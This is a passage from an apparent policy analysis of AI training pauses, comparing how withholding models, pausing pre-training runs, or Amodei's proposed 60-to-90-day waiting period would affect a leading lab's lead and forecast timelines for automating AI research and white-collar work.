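- If it trains on and withholds, its private models speed up its own work while followers use weaker ones. The leader moves faster than its former pace, so its lead grows faster than in the table.
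- If it stops training and withholds, followers have to rely on their own models. Those models improve as the followers do, and could eventually push $s$ above one. At 1.5, a six-month gap would last four months.

For this reason, a pause that stops only the largest training runs differs from a pause in research. Lifland's model suggests that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The leader would keep almost all of its lead, and there would be almost no extra time for safety work.

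Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a lab couldn't use a significantly stronger new model to improve future ones. Lifland projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. Both figures are very uncertain. If followers didn't slow down at all, the delay would shorten the leader's six-month lead to four months at the first milestone and perhaps only one at the second. But if the waiting period also delayed releases, followers that get research help from the leader's public models would slow down too. The leader would then lose less of its lead, whether or not those followers had ever distilled anything.
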